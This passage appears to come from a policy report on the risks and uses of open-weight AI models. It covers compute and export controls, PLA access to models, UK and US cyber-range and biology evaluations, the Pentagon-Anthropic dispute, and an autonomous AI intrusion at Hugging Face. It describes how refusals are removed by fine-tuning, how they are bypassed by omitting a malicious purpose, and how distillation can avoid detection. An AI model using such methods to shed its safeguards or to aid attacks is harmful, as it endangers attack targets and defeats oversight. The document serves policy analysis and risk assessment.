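$$\text{training} \approx 6ND \qquad \text{running} \approx 2NT$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, $D$ is the number of tokens in its training data, and $T$ is the number it later reads or writes for its users. Running the model takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. Training takes those two operations plus about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. The totals are equal when $T = 3D$, so a model trained on 15 trillion tokens will have used as much computation in running as in training once it has processed 45 trillion tokens for users.

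If 100,000 officers each put 100,000 tokens a day through the model (both figures are invented), running it would take about 12 years to use as much computation as training it did. Over the first year, downloading the model for free would save their army about 92 percent of the computation it would otherwise need. If each officer instead had software agents that processed 10 million tokens a day, running the model would use as much computation as training it in 45 days. After a year, training would account for only about a ninth of the combined total, so the army would still need almost as many chips as if it had trained the model itself.

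The formula leaves out failed experiments, which add to the chip time needed for training, and the time chips spend waiting for weights from memory, which adds to the chip time needed for running. It also doesn't account for the type of chip. Training a leading model requires thousands of fast chips linked closely together, but separate groups of slower chips can each run a copy. Chinese chips can therefore replace US chips more easily for running models than for training them. McFaul and Bresnick note that DeepSeek and Alibaba have committed to running more of their models on domestic chips.

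The PLA and the institutions around it still want American chips. Reuters found that over two years, academics at a PLA university and at other Chinese universities with a history of defense research filed 35 patent applications that mentioned Nvidia's A100 and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend. A senior PLA researcher told Reuters that US restrictions had affected his center's AI research "to some degree". C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, examined Chinese purchasing contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found universities and institutes buying at least 56 restricted American-designed chips, worth about $1.7 million. That is fewer than the 64 accelerators Moonshot recommends for running Kimi K3. Nvidia has dismissed such quantities as too small to matter. That is fair for any one purchase, but public contracts can't show how many chips arrive by other routes.

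A published model can also reduce the number of chips a rival needs to develop its own. The model file shows the network's design, and a technical paper often explains much of the training, so the rival can skip some of its own trial runs. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told NTIA that leading Chinese laboratories had used Llama's design and training process to build models that performed about as well as Llama. The laboratories still had to train those models themselves.

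Chinese laboratories now build on one another's open models. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, Luong (2026) argues that they can work close to the frontier with limited computing power because of this open ecosystem. If she is right, Chinese releases now weaken the chip controls more than American releases do.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not import the best chips could rent them in another country. Sellers have needed a license since November 2023 to ship advanced chips to the foreign offices of Chinese companies, as Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* explains. But this did not stop a Malaysian data center from buying the chips and letting a Chinese customer use them over the internet. A rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which took effect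 on November 19, 2026, was meant to keep companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS 2026).

Under the rule, an exporter needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 rates about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Linked data centers count as one, and data centers already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license.

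The rule applies equally to training and running models, so a Chinese company that wants to run a free downloaded model abroad for millions of users faces the same limit as one that wants to train its own. But the threshold leaves a lot of room for running a model, since 760 comparable chips could hold about eleven copies of K3 at 64 chips per copy.

The rule will probably have little direct effect on the PLA. In recent notices, the PLA asks for isolated networks, which a data center in Malaysia can't serve, although in one from July 2024 it asked a supplier for time on Nvidia chips. The rule mainly affects the commercial laboratories whose models the PLA adopts. McFaul and Bresnick see this as the reason to restrict computing power, since slowing the laboratories also slows the military. The rule can't affect models that the laboratories have already published.

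The same rule removed an export control on some model weights. That control came from a Biden administration rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration had declined to enforce. It never covered published weights, so removing it changed nothing for open models. The US currently controls exports of chips but not of model weights.

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, case by case. According to the law firm Fenwick, one condition is that recipients will not transfer weights trained on those chips to users they have not disclosed to the US government. Read literally, this would bar a Chinese laboratory from publishing the weights of a model it had trained on licensed H200s, because anyone could then obtain them. It is unclear whether the government would enforce the condition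 that way.

### What American releases have added, and what another would add

Earlier American releases probably helped China's military most through the country's civilian laboratories. The Chinese models that borrowed from Llama's design belong to the industry that now supplies the PLA, while ChatBIT may never have left the research stage. Nobody knows how much time the releases saved, but months seem more plausible than years. The laboratories already had money, chips and skilled staff, and Google researchers had published the basic design of modern language models in 2017.

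Openly releasing an American model no better than K3 would now add very little to the PLA's capabilities. The PLA already has K3, and its buyers favor domestic technology for what Beijing calls "algorithmic sovereignty". It can also buy directly from Chinese companies, so it doesn't depend on them publishing their weights. The House committees reported, with "moderate confidence", that a PLA cyber-espionage unit had a channel to Zhipu, after people associated with the unit repeatedly visited Zhipu's headquarters.

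Russia depends more than China does on other countries' decisions to release model weights. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). If it did, the PLA would keep its access, but Russian developers could lose the newest Chinese weights. They would then gain more from an American release than they do now.

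Publishing a model well ahead of the best Chinese ones would give China's military capabilities it can't yet get from domestic models. Based on scaling01's forecast, China's military would have gained an 11-month head start, less the time needed to put the model to use, if Anthropic had published Claude Mythos Preview when it announced the model. The head start would have been shorter in hacking. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's report from September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) about as well as Mythos Preview, which was then five months old.

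An American model with a clear lead would also be ideal for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Chinese military researchers have already trained systems on the outputs of closed OpenAI and Anthropic models. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes Chinese work on distilling models without detection. If the researchers had the weights, they could run the model themselves and would not need to hide the distillation from its developer. They could also see the probability the model assigns to every possible next token, which is more informative than the finished text that a closed service usually returns. They would still need chips to generate the training data and to run the systems they trained on it.

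## Hacking and biological weapons once safeguards are removed

Criminal gangs and lone extremists usually can't hire specialists to break into a power company or study a pathogen, as a state can, so a capable AI model could add more to their abilities than to a state's. Closed AI services try to keep such people out, but the only safeguard that comes with a downloaded model is its training to refuse harmful requests, and users can remove that.

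### Why refusals don't last

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests after it has already learned most of what it knows. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep Ignorance* that this late training doesn't erase the underlying knowledge. A model that refuses to answer a question may still contain the answer, and a little more training can bring it out. Earlier attempts at tamper-resistant safeguards had failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning (a step is one small adjustment of the weights).

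Removing a model's refusals needn't make it less capable. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI retrained a copy of the company's open model gpt-oss-120b until it refused almost nothing, and its scores on general science questions stayed about the same. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that only one person has to do this, because anyone can pass on the altered copy. Transformer reports that Hugging Face already offers thousands of copies without refusals, and that hundreds of altered versions of gpt-oss have appeared. A company can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when it fine-tunes the model on ordinary data.

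An attacker may not need to remove a model's safeguards. CAISI gave GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai), 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to build exploits without stating a malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its hacking test. The wording of the tasks probably explains why CAISI saw GLM-5.2 refuse and SaferAI didn't. A competent attacker would leave out the malicious purpose, and a model can't refuse every remaining exploit request because defenders write exploits too.

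### How far open models trail in hacking

In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with older closed models. The comparison included 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. Eighteen of them suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight require at least ten years of experience. UK AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to break through without human help. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and UK AISI estimates it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to TechInformed, the steps begin with scouting the network and go on to stealing passwords, moving between machines and finally copying out data.

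On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On the ranges, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI therefore estimated that GLM-5.2 lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI also found in its own tests that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6.

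The estimate understates how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lags. V4 Pro matched the five-month-old Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, but on the cyber range The Last Ones it did worse than the seven-month-old Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model even when it was new, V4 Pro's lag on that range must have been more than seven months. UK AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them and can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or just can't keep a long task going.

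The open models were cheaper to run. A range attempt of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4 Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. They used The Last Ones and ExploitBench. ExploitBench contains 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and it scores how far a model gets with each one, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code on the target. The American models' ExploitBench score in the table comes from The Decoder.

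| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that gave full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 finished The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts. Four closed models had already done so, and the best succeeded in seven of ten attempts. K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting what the evaluators asked. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it a way in.

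A success rate of one in ten is more useful against some targets than others. Wallace and colleagues note that an attacker can try hundreds of times when searching a program's public source code for flaws, but not on a live network, where each failure may raise an alarm. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so it can't show how K3 would fare on a live network.

The Decoder suggests that distillation explains K3's uneven abilities. If so, K3 would have learned little about advanced hacking from Claude, because Anthropic's filters block such questions. That would mean a closed model's safeguards can also slow down an open model. The security company Irregular found K3 somewhat stronger than these scores suggest. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that a self-hosted K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a challenge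 in CyScenarioBench, the company's set of multi-stage attacks. No publicly evaluated model had solved any of these challenges by the end of 2025, and closed models first did so early in 2026. In Irregular's hardest tests, which involve open-ended research on real software, K3 found no verified flaws.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro catches up with Claude Mythos 5

Any protection from Anthropic's filters was short-lived. Moonshot released an improved model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026 and published its weights in November. On December 8, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model matched Mythos 5, which dates from June 2026, on three new cyber ranges. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that Anthropic restricts who can use Mythos and that the US government ordered the company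 in June to bar foreign nationals.

On a small company network called Doing Life, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. With so few attempts, it's safest to treat the two models as equal. K3.1 Pro never refused, and each success cost about $42.

Doing Life is also better protected than The Last Ones. It has antivirus software on every machine and weaker login methods switched off, according to *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026). However, it has no human defenders.

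K3.1 Pro was four months behind Mythos 5 measured by release date, or five months measured to the publication of its weights. That is within the range UK AISI gave in July, and the institute concluded that the lag had broadly held. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a slightly longer lag for Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the leading open model on Epoch AI's hacking index. But even if the lag is steady, people with no special access can do more each month. In July the best open model could occasionally break into a network with weak defenses. By November the best open model could do the same to a network with the basic protections that many small companies lack.

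Closed models have meanwhile improved. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range, in every run they completed. The range has stronger security controls, and its builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find. K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 both failed on it. Martin writes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027. UK AISI regards the interval as preparation time for defenders, who can use the closed models first.

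### Do the tests understate open models?

UK AISI says that its July setup probably underestimated open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of each one. Its token limit may matter more. Every model got the same 100 million tokens, but attackers are limited by money, and the price of one Opus run would pay for about 70 runs of V4 Pro. More runs help only if the model sometimes succeeds, as K3 did.

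The American models also had their safeguards switched off in these tests, so the results compare ability fairly. But ordinary customers of closed services get versions that block much of this work, while anyone can use K3.1 Pro as UK AISI tested it. The most capable hacking model available to people without special access may already be an open one.

Evaluators mostly test a model as released, though an attacker could train it further. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking puzzles, but its hacking ability barely improved. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and without hints it failed every cyber range, a simulated network used to practice attacks. Most of its failures came from problems that had little to do with security, such as misjudging time limits, misusing its tools and giving up on promising approaches.

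K3.1 Pro is a reason not to rely on that result, because a test on release day can't measure what further training would add. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training on top, aimed at hundreds of kinds of task. Its score on Moonshot's own exploit test rose from 33 percent to 81 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. A criminal gang couldn't afford training on that scale, but a state could, and it could start from the published weights just as Moonshot did.

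Some features of the tests make open models look more dangerous than they are. ExploitBench is public, so a developer could tune a model to score well on it. Results from the cyber ranges also overstate what any model could do against a company whose security staff are actively defending its network.

### Recorded attacks

Criminals have used open-weight models since at least 2023, when the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot for writing fraudulent emails. It ran on GPT-J, an open model from 2021. In 2025 another security company, Cato Networks, found that a newer chatbot sold under the WormGPT name ran on Mistral's Mixtral. Also in 2025, APT28's malware sent requests to Qwen and ran the answers as commands on victims' computers. ESET, an antivirus company, reported ransomware that used a local copy of gpt-oss-20b to write its code, but researchers at New York University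 explained that they had made it as an experiment.

None of these cases required a model nearly as capable as K3. An older model can write a convincing email or a few system commands, and hackers did both without any model. The cases are evidence that criminals and spies will use open weights, but not that the weights made their attacks much worse.

The public record probably misses a lot of hacking done with self-hosted models. When Anthropic exposed a Chinese state group in November 2025 for using Claude to target about 30 organizations, it could examine the group's requests to Claude. If the group had hosted its own model, investigators would have had only the traces left on victims' computers. The small number of reported cases is therefore only weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

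The cost of hardware limits who can hide in this way. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Zhipu co-wrote, argues that most misuse of the largest open models will come from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning these models takes so much computing power and skill. Criminals without those resources would have to use a hosting company, which could cut them off.

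### What tests have found in biology

GLM-5.2 answered CAISI's sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. The test measures only whether a model complies and how much relevant detail it gives, so a confident wrong answer scores as well as a correct one. Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. The results therefore show how well the safeguards work when users only prompt the model.

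A more direct way to judge the danger is to modify the model as an attacker would and measure how capable it becomes. Wallace and colleagues did this with gpt-oss before OpenAI released it. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing time who couldn't build such a model from scratch. They trained a copy of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, use a web browser and do better at biology. They then tested it on written questions about creating biological threats, questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and laboratory procedures that contained errors.

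The altered model beat the approximate expert score on the long written questions. It did worse than experts at finding errors in procedures, although OpenAI had created training material for that task. It scored below OpenAI's closed o3 model on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and beat o3 by one point on that one. In separate tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

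OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that even this version did not reach the company's "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It also reports that another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most tests.

This remains one of the most thorough tests that a developer has published before releasing weights, but its comparisons are uneven. OpenAI did not give rival open models the same hostile training, so it underestimated what they could do and probably overstated what gpt-oss added. It also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking o3. If jailbreaking o3 is harder than OpenAI assumed, the release of gpt-oss added more than the scores suggest.

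Wallace and colleagues also warn that if progress continues, even small open models may reach the High level.

### What a test score says about a real weapon

All of these biology tests use text, but making a biological weapon also requires materials, equipment, practical skill and a way to avoid being caught. Most of the test questions are also harmless stand-ins for questions about real weapons, which would be dangerous to publish.

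Some tests of a model's ability to help with biological weapons are poor stand-ins for practical work. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP-Bio, a widely used set of four-option multiple-choice questions, while random guessing would score 25 percent. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench comes closer to practical work. Biologists with doctorates wrote out procedures that they had carried out themselves and that aren't available online, then described what happens when a particular step goes wrong. The model has to identify the mistake.

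A low score on such a test is more informative than a high one. A model that can't find an error in a written procedure is unlikely to help a beginner fix mistakes the beginner can't describe. But even with a model that finds the errors, a beginner may still fail for reasons that no written test covers.

Experiments with people measure more directly how much AI models help. In January 2024, RAND, an American research institute, reported that teams planning a biological attack on paper did no better with a chatbot and the internet than with the internet alone. The same month, OpenAI found that GPT-4 gave 100 biologists and students a small but statistically insignificant advantage on similar tasks. Opponents of restricting open weights could fairly cite these results at the time.

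The 2024 experiments are out of date because the models have changed so much. In 2025 Anthropic said it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make biological weapons, and OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology. Both companies kept these models closed and added protections. The Next Web reports that SaferAI now puts GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. If so, people can probably already download a model about as capable as those that worried the two companies in 2025. Nobody has shown that such a model would enable a novice to build a working weapon, but the 2024 experiments are no longer a reason to think it wouldn't.

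### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Since users can remove a model's refusals, some researchers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. They searched the text for terms related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two of the terms, which was 8 to 9 percent of the total. In a milder version, a small AI classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power that training did.

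On questions that gave no answer choices to compare, the filtered models did no better than chance on the dangerous topics. They did about as well as an unfiltered model on other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in about 10,000 steps. The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning it, and lasted more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly undid the best earlier method, did not restore the knowledge.

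Partial filtering seems to achieve much less. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. According to Wallace and colleagues, gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that OpenAI trained without those cuts.

Even the stricter method has serious limits. The fine-tuning attack took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, so a determined attacker could easily continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training text would be harder to get than computing power. WMDP's questions and texts cost more than $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material would take rarer expertise. The difficulty of getting this text would stop most individuals, but not a state. If anyone who obtained it shared the retrained model, others would no longer need the text.

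A filtered model can also use dangerous information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied the summary of a relevant scientific paper with each question, the filtered models answered well. Another safeguard, which disrupts how a model processes dangerous topics, made them much worse at this. But no combination of defenses stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it relevant documents.

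O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model adds little by looking the information up, because the person using it could do the same. This is only partly convincing, because a beginner may be able to find a paper but not understand it, and language models are good at explaining papers.

It's also uncertain whether the results apply to larger models. The tested models had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than K3, and were not trained as chatbots or agents. A much more capable model might infer some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology that the filter leaves in. The experiment also covered only knowledge. Other researchers have found that filtering out toxic text does not reliably stop a model from producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general habits.

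Hacking ability is harder to remove from a model than knowledge of biology, because it uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming, which many customers want. Constantin reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training before release to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's exploit test, a version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent. K3 had solved 33 percent, so removing the material took away only about a sixth of the improvement.

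This measure was weaker than the one O'Brien and colleagues tested, because K3.1 Pro started from K3 and kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. Moonshot's restraint also did little to limit what attackers can get. Those who find K3.1 Pro too weak at hacking can download DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, which scored 85.7 percent on the same test.

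## Use by US defense agencies and by cyber defenders

Defense agencies, and security teams that have to examine real attack code, value open weights for the same reason criminals do, which is that the developer can't control them. Some of this work requires open weights, but a closed model would work just as well for much of it.

### What an agency gains by holding the weights

A lot of military and intelligence work takes place on classified networks that aren't connected to the internet, or aboard ships and vehicles that often lose their connection. An agency that has a model's weights can run the model in these settings and fine-tune it on secret documents without showing them to the developer. A closed model can run on a classified network too, but its developer or a cloud company has to install it. The government may then have to vet both the developer and the contractor that builds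 software on the model, according to CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (2024).

CSIS's strongest argument is about maintenance. Armed forces have long struggled to get equipment serviced at a fair price when only the manufacturer has the technical data. For its Future Long-Range Assault Aircraft, the US Army chose a company that offered full access to this data over one that bid $3.6 billion less. A military AI system also needs servicing, because someone has to retune the model as conditions change. Contractors can compete for that work if the weights are open, but an agency using a closed model depends on the developer, which is unlikely to give its weights to a competitor.

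CSIS also hoped that open models would give the Pentagon more suppliers. Training a leading model costs so much that few companies may survive, and CSIS compared this risk to the mergers among arms makers after the Pentagon's 1993 "Last Supper" dinner. But it conceded that wealthy companies also built many of the competitive open models. The extra competition would come mainly from smaller firms that adapt models. CSIS called its evidence preliminary and asked the Pentagon to record where it used open models and how much they saved.

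Open weights also appeal to agencies because an agency that has them can test a model in secret as often as it likes and measure what happens inside it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told an interviewer that open source "frankly enhanced" safety and security, TechSpot reports. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open models, so Huang has an interest in their spread. Testing can still miss hidden flaws, however, and nobody can tell how a model will behave just by reading its weights.

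Whether an agency saves money by running an open model itself depends on how much it uses the model. A cluster like the one Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 costs a little over $2 million, or roughly $500,000 a year over four years, before electricity and staff. If a closed service charged $5 per million tokens (an invented price), $500,000 would buy 100 billion tokens a year. An agency that used fewer than about 275 million tokens a day would save money by paying for the service.

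Most of these gains come from the agency having the weights, whether or not the public has them too. The government can sometimes get weights privately. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI agreed to put one of its closed reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Publishing the weights also lets an agency use a model without negotiating with the developer, and lets any contractor learn to work with the model before bidding.

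### Open models in US service

The public record of US deployments consists mostly of announcements:

- **November 2024:** Meta allowed US defense and intelligence agencies and their contractors to use Llama, despite the ban on military use in its license. Scale AI, a contractor, announced Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 that it had fine-tuned on military doctrine.
- **April 2025:** Booz Allen Hamilton, another contractor, and Meta announced that they had put a version of Llama on the International Space Station, where astronauts could consult documents without a link to Earth.
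- **September 2025:** The General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, added Llama to its approved AI tools.
- **October 2025:** The start-up EdgeRunner AI presented a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b for soldiers to use on a laptop without a network.
- **May 2026:** Eight companies agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Digital Today reports that Nvidia will provide its open Nemotron models and Reflection AI will provide other open-weight systems, for networks that handle secret and top-secret material.

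NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* also announces that Palantir, whose software the US military uses to analyze intelligence, will bring Nemotron to government networks that are cut off from all others.

It is hard to tell how much use any of this has led to. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told Breaking Defense (2026) in a discussion of the May agreements that open source was "a new effort here at the department," which suggests that the earlier Llama projects had remained small. *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (Obis, 2026) notes that the Pentagon gave no date for putting the new models on classified networks. The department's own AI platform, GenAI.mil, passed 1.3 million users within five months of its launch, but they have mainly used closed models such as Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, so the figure is not a good measure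 of demand for open ones.

There is also little evidence on how well these models perform. EdgeRunner reported that its small model, fine-tuned on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites, matched or beat GPT-5 on most of the company's tests of military knowledge. This supports the claim that a specialized open model can compete with a much larger closed one on a narrow subject. But EdgeRunner wrote the tests and sells the model, and a model that can answer questions about tactics may not be able to plan an operation. Weapons experts told The Intercept that the advice on choosing bombs in an advertisement for Defense Llama was worthless.

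Which model people use may matter less than what they can connect it to. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites a US official who said that 20 minutes with Claude at home replaced four hours of work on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil had no API and didn't allow staff to build agents, a problem that downloading a different model wouldn't solve.

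### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

By early 2026 the Pentagon depended on Claude for much of its classified AI work. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that sorts and analyzes intelligence. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives this timeline from the court record. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on February 26. Hegseth formally declared Claude a "supply chain risk" on March 3, and on March 6 the department ordered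 its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The Pentagon argues that a military can't depend on a tool whose maker may object to a lawful mission. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three D.C. Circuit judges agreed that the department had good grounds for concern. Restrictions that Anthropic built into Claude had more than once stopped it from carrying out government users' requests. Anthropic and the department had also disagreed over whether their contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation already under way.

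Anthropic argues that the two prohibited uses are too open to abuse, and that the government was free to buy from another company but not to punish Anthropic. The designation is based on a law about the risk that someone will sabotage or manipulate a product. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in Northern California had accepted a similar argument in August. She noted that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which hardly suggested "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur", as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports.

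The two rulings concern separate designations under different laws, so both can stand for now. Lin struck down one designation on August 27 but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). The D.C. Circuit upheld the other on September 25. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

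The Pentagon has stopped using Claude. According to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), it had planned to finish removing it by the end of August but took until about October because so many systems contained Claude. The delay supports CSIS's argument about maintenance, because the Pentagon needed about seven months to change over even though it had several willing suppliers.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is weaker evidence for open weights than it first appears. Michael told Vincent that relying on a single model, whoever made it, had been a mistake. He wanted to use several models, and he praised OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, both closed, as replacements for Claude. The Pentagon therefore got rid of Anthropic's conditions by finding other vendors of closed models that would accept "lawful operational use".

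Open weights would give a defense agency more lasting independence. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that a government with the weights "commands the capability on its own terms". A vendor can't cut off its access, and the government's own programmers can train away refusals that interfere with a mission. But it would still depend on others for the next model. An agency that kept an open model from early 2025 would now have a model far behind those of both its closed suppliers and its adversaries. Grogan plays this down by arguing that open models had already reached the frontier, but measurements of the lag between open and closed models don't support that claim.

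Using open-weight models also removes a possible safeguard for human rights. Anthropic could try to enforce its prohibition on mass surveillance of Americans from outside the government, but a developer that publishes its weights has no practical way to impose such a limit. If the Defense Department used open-weight models, Americans would have to rely on the Constitution, Congress, the courts and the department's own rules.

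### The July 2026 letter

Defense agencies can often persuade a closed developer to meet their needs, but a hospital or a volunteer software project has much less bargaining power. The companies that oppose limits on open weights have made cyber defense a large part of their case. They presented that case on July 24, 2026, amid proposals in Washington to restrict open models, in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with about 270 signatories. The signatories include Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Amazon, Palantir and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. OpenAI and Google, whose best models are closed, also appear on a later version of the list, but Anthropic does not. Many signatories sell chips, hosting or software that people use with open models.

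The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models with "comparable capabilities" to detect attacks, simulate them and respond. Open models let many teams look for and repair flaws. Relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure, because outsiders can't examine them and hackers may breach the companies that run them. The signatories admit that developers lose control of released weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to give researchers and start-ups more access to computing power, datasets and evaluation tools. They also want it to treat distillation as a normal technique and deal separately with unlawful copying of closed models.

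The argument that defenders need open weights is incomplete. Defenders may need a model as good as the attackers', but they could use a closed one, and the best closed models are ahead of the open ones. Open weights are necessary only if closed services refuse legitimate defensive work or defenders can't share their data with those services. Closed services refused such work at Hugging Face earlier that month.

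### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI system carried out from start to finish. A malicious dataset made one of the company's servers run the intruder's code. The system's AI agents then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. They left a log of more than 17,000 events.

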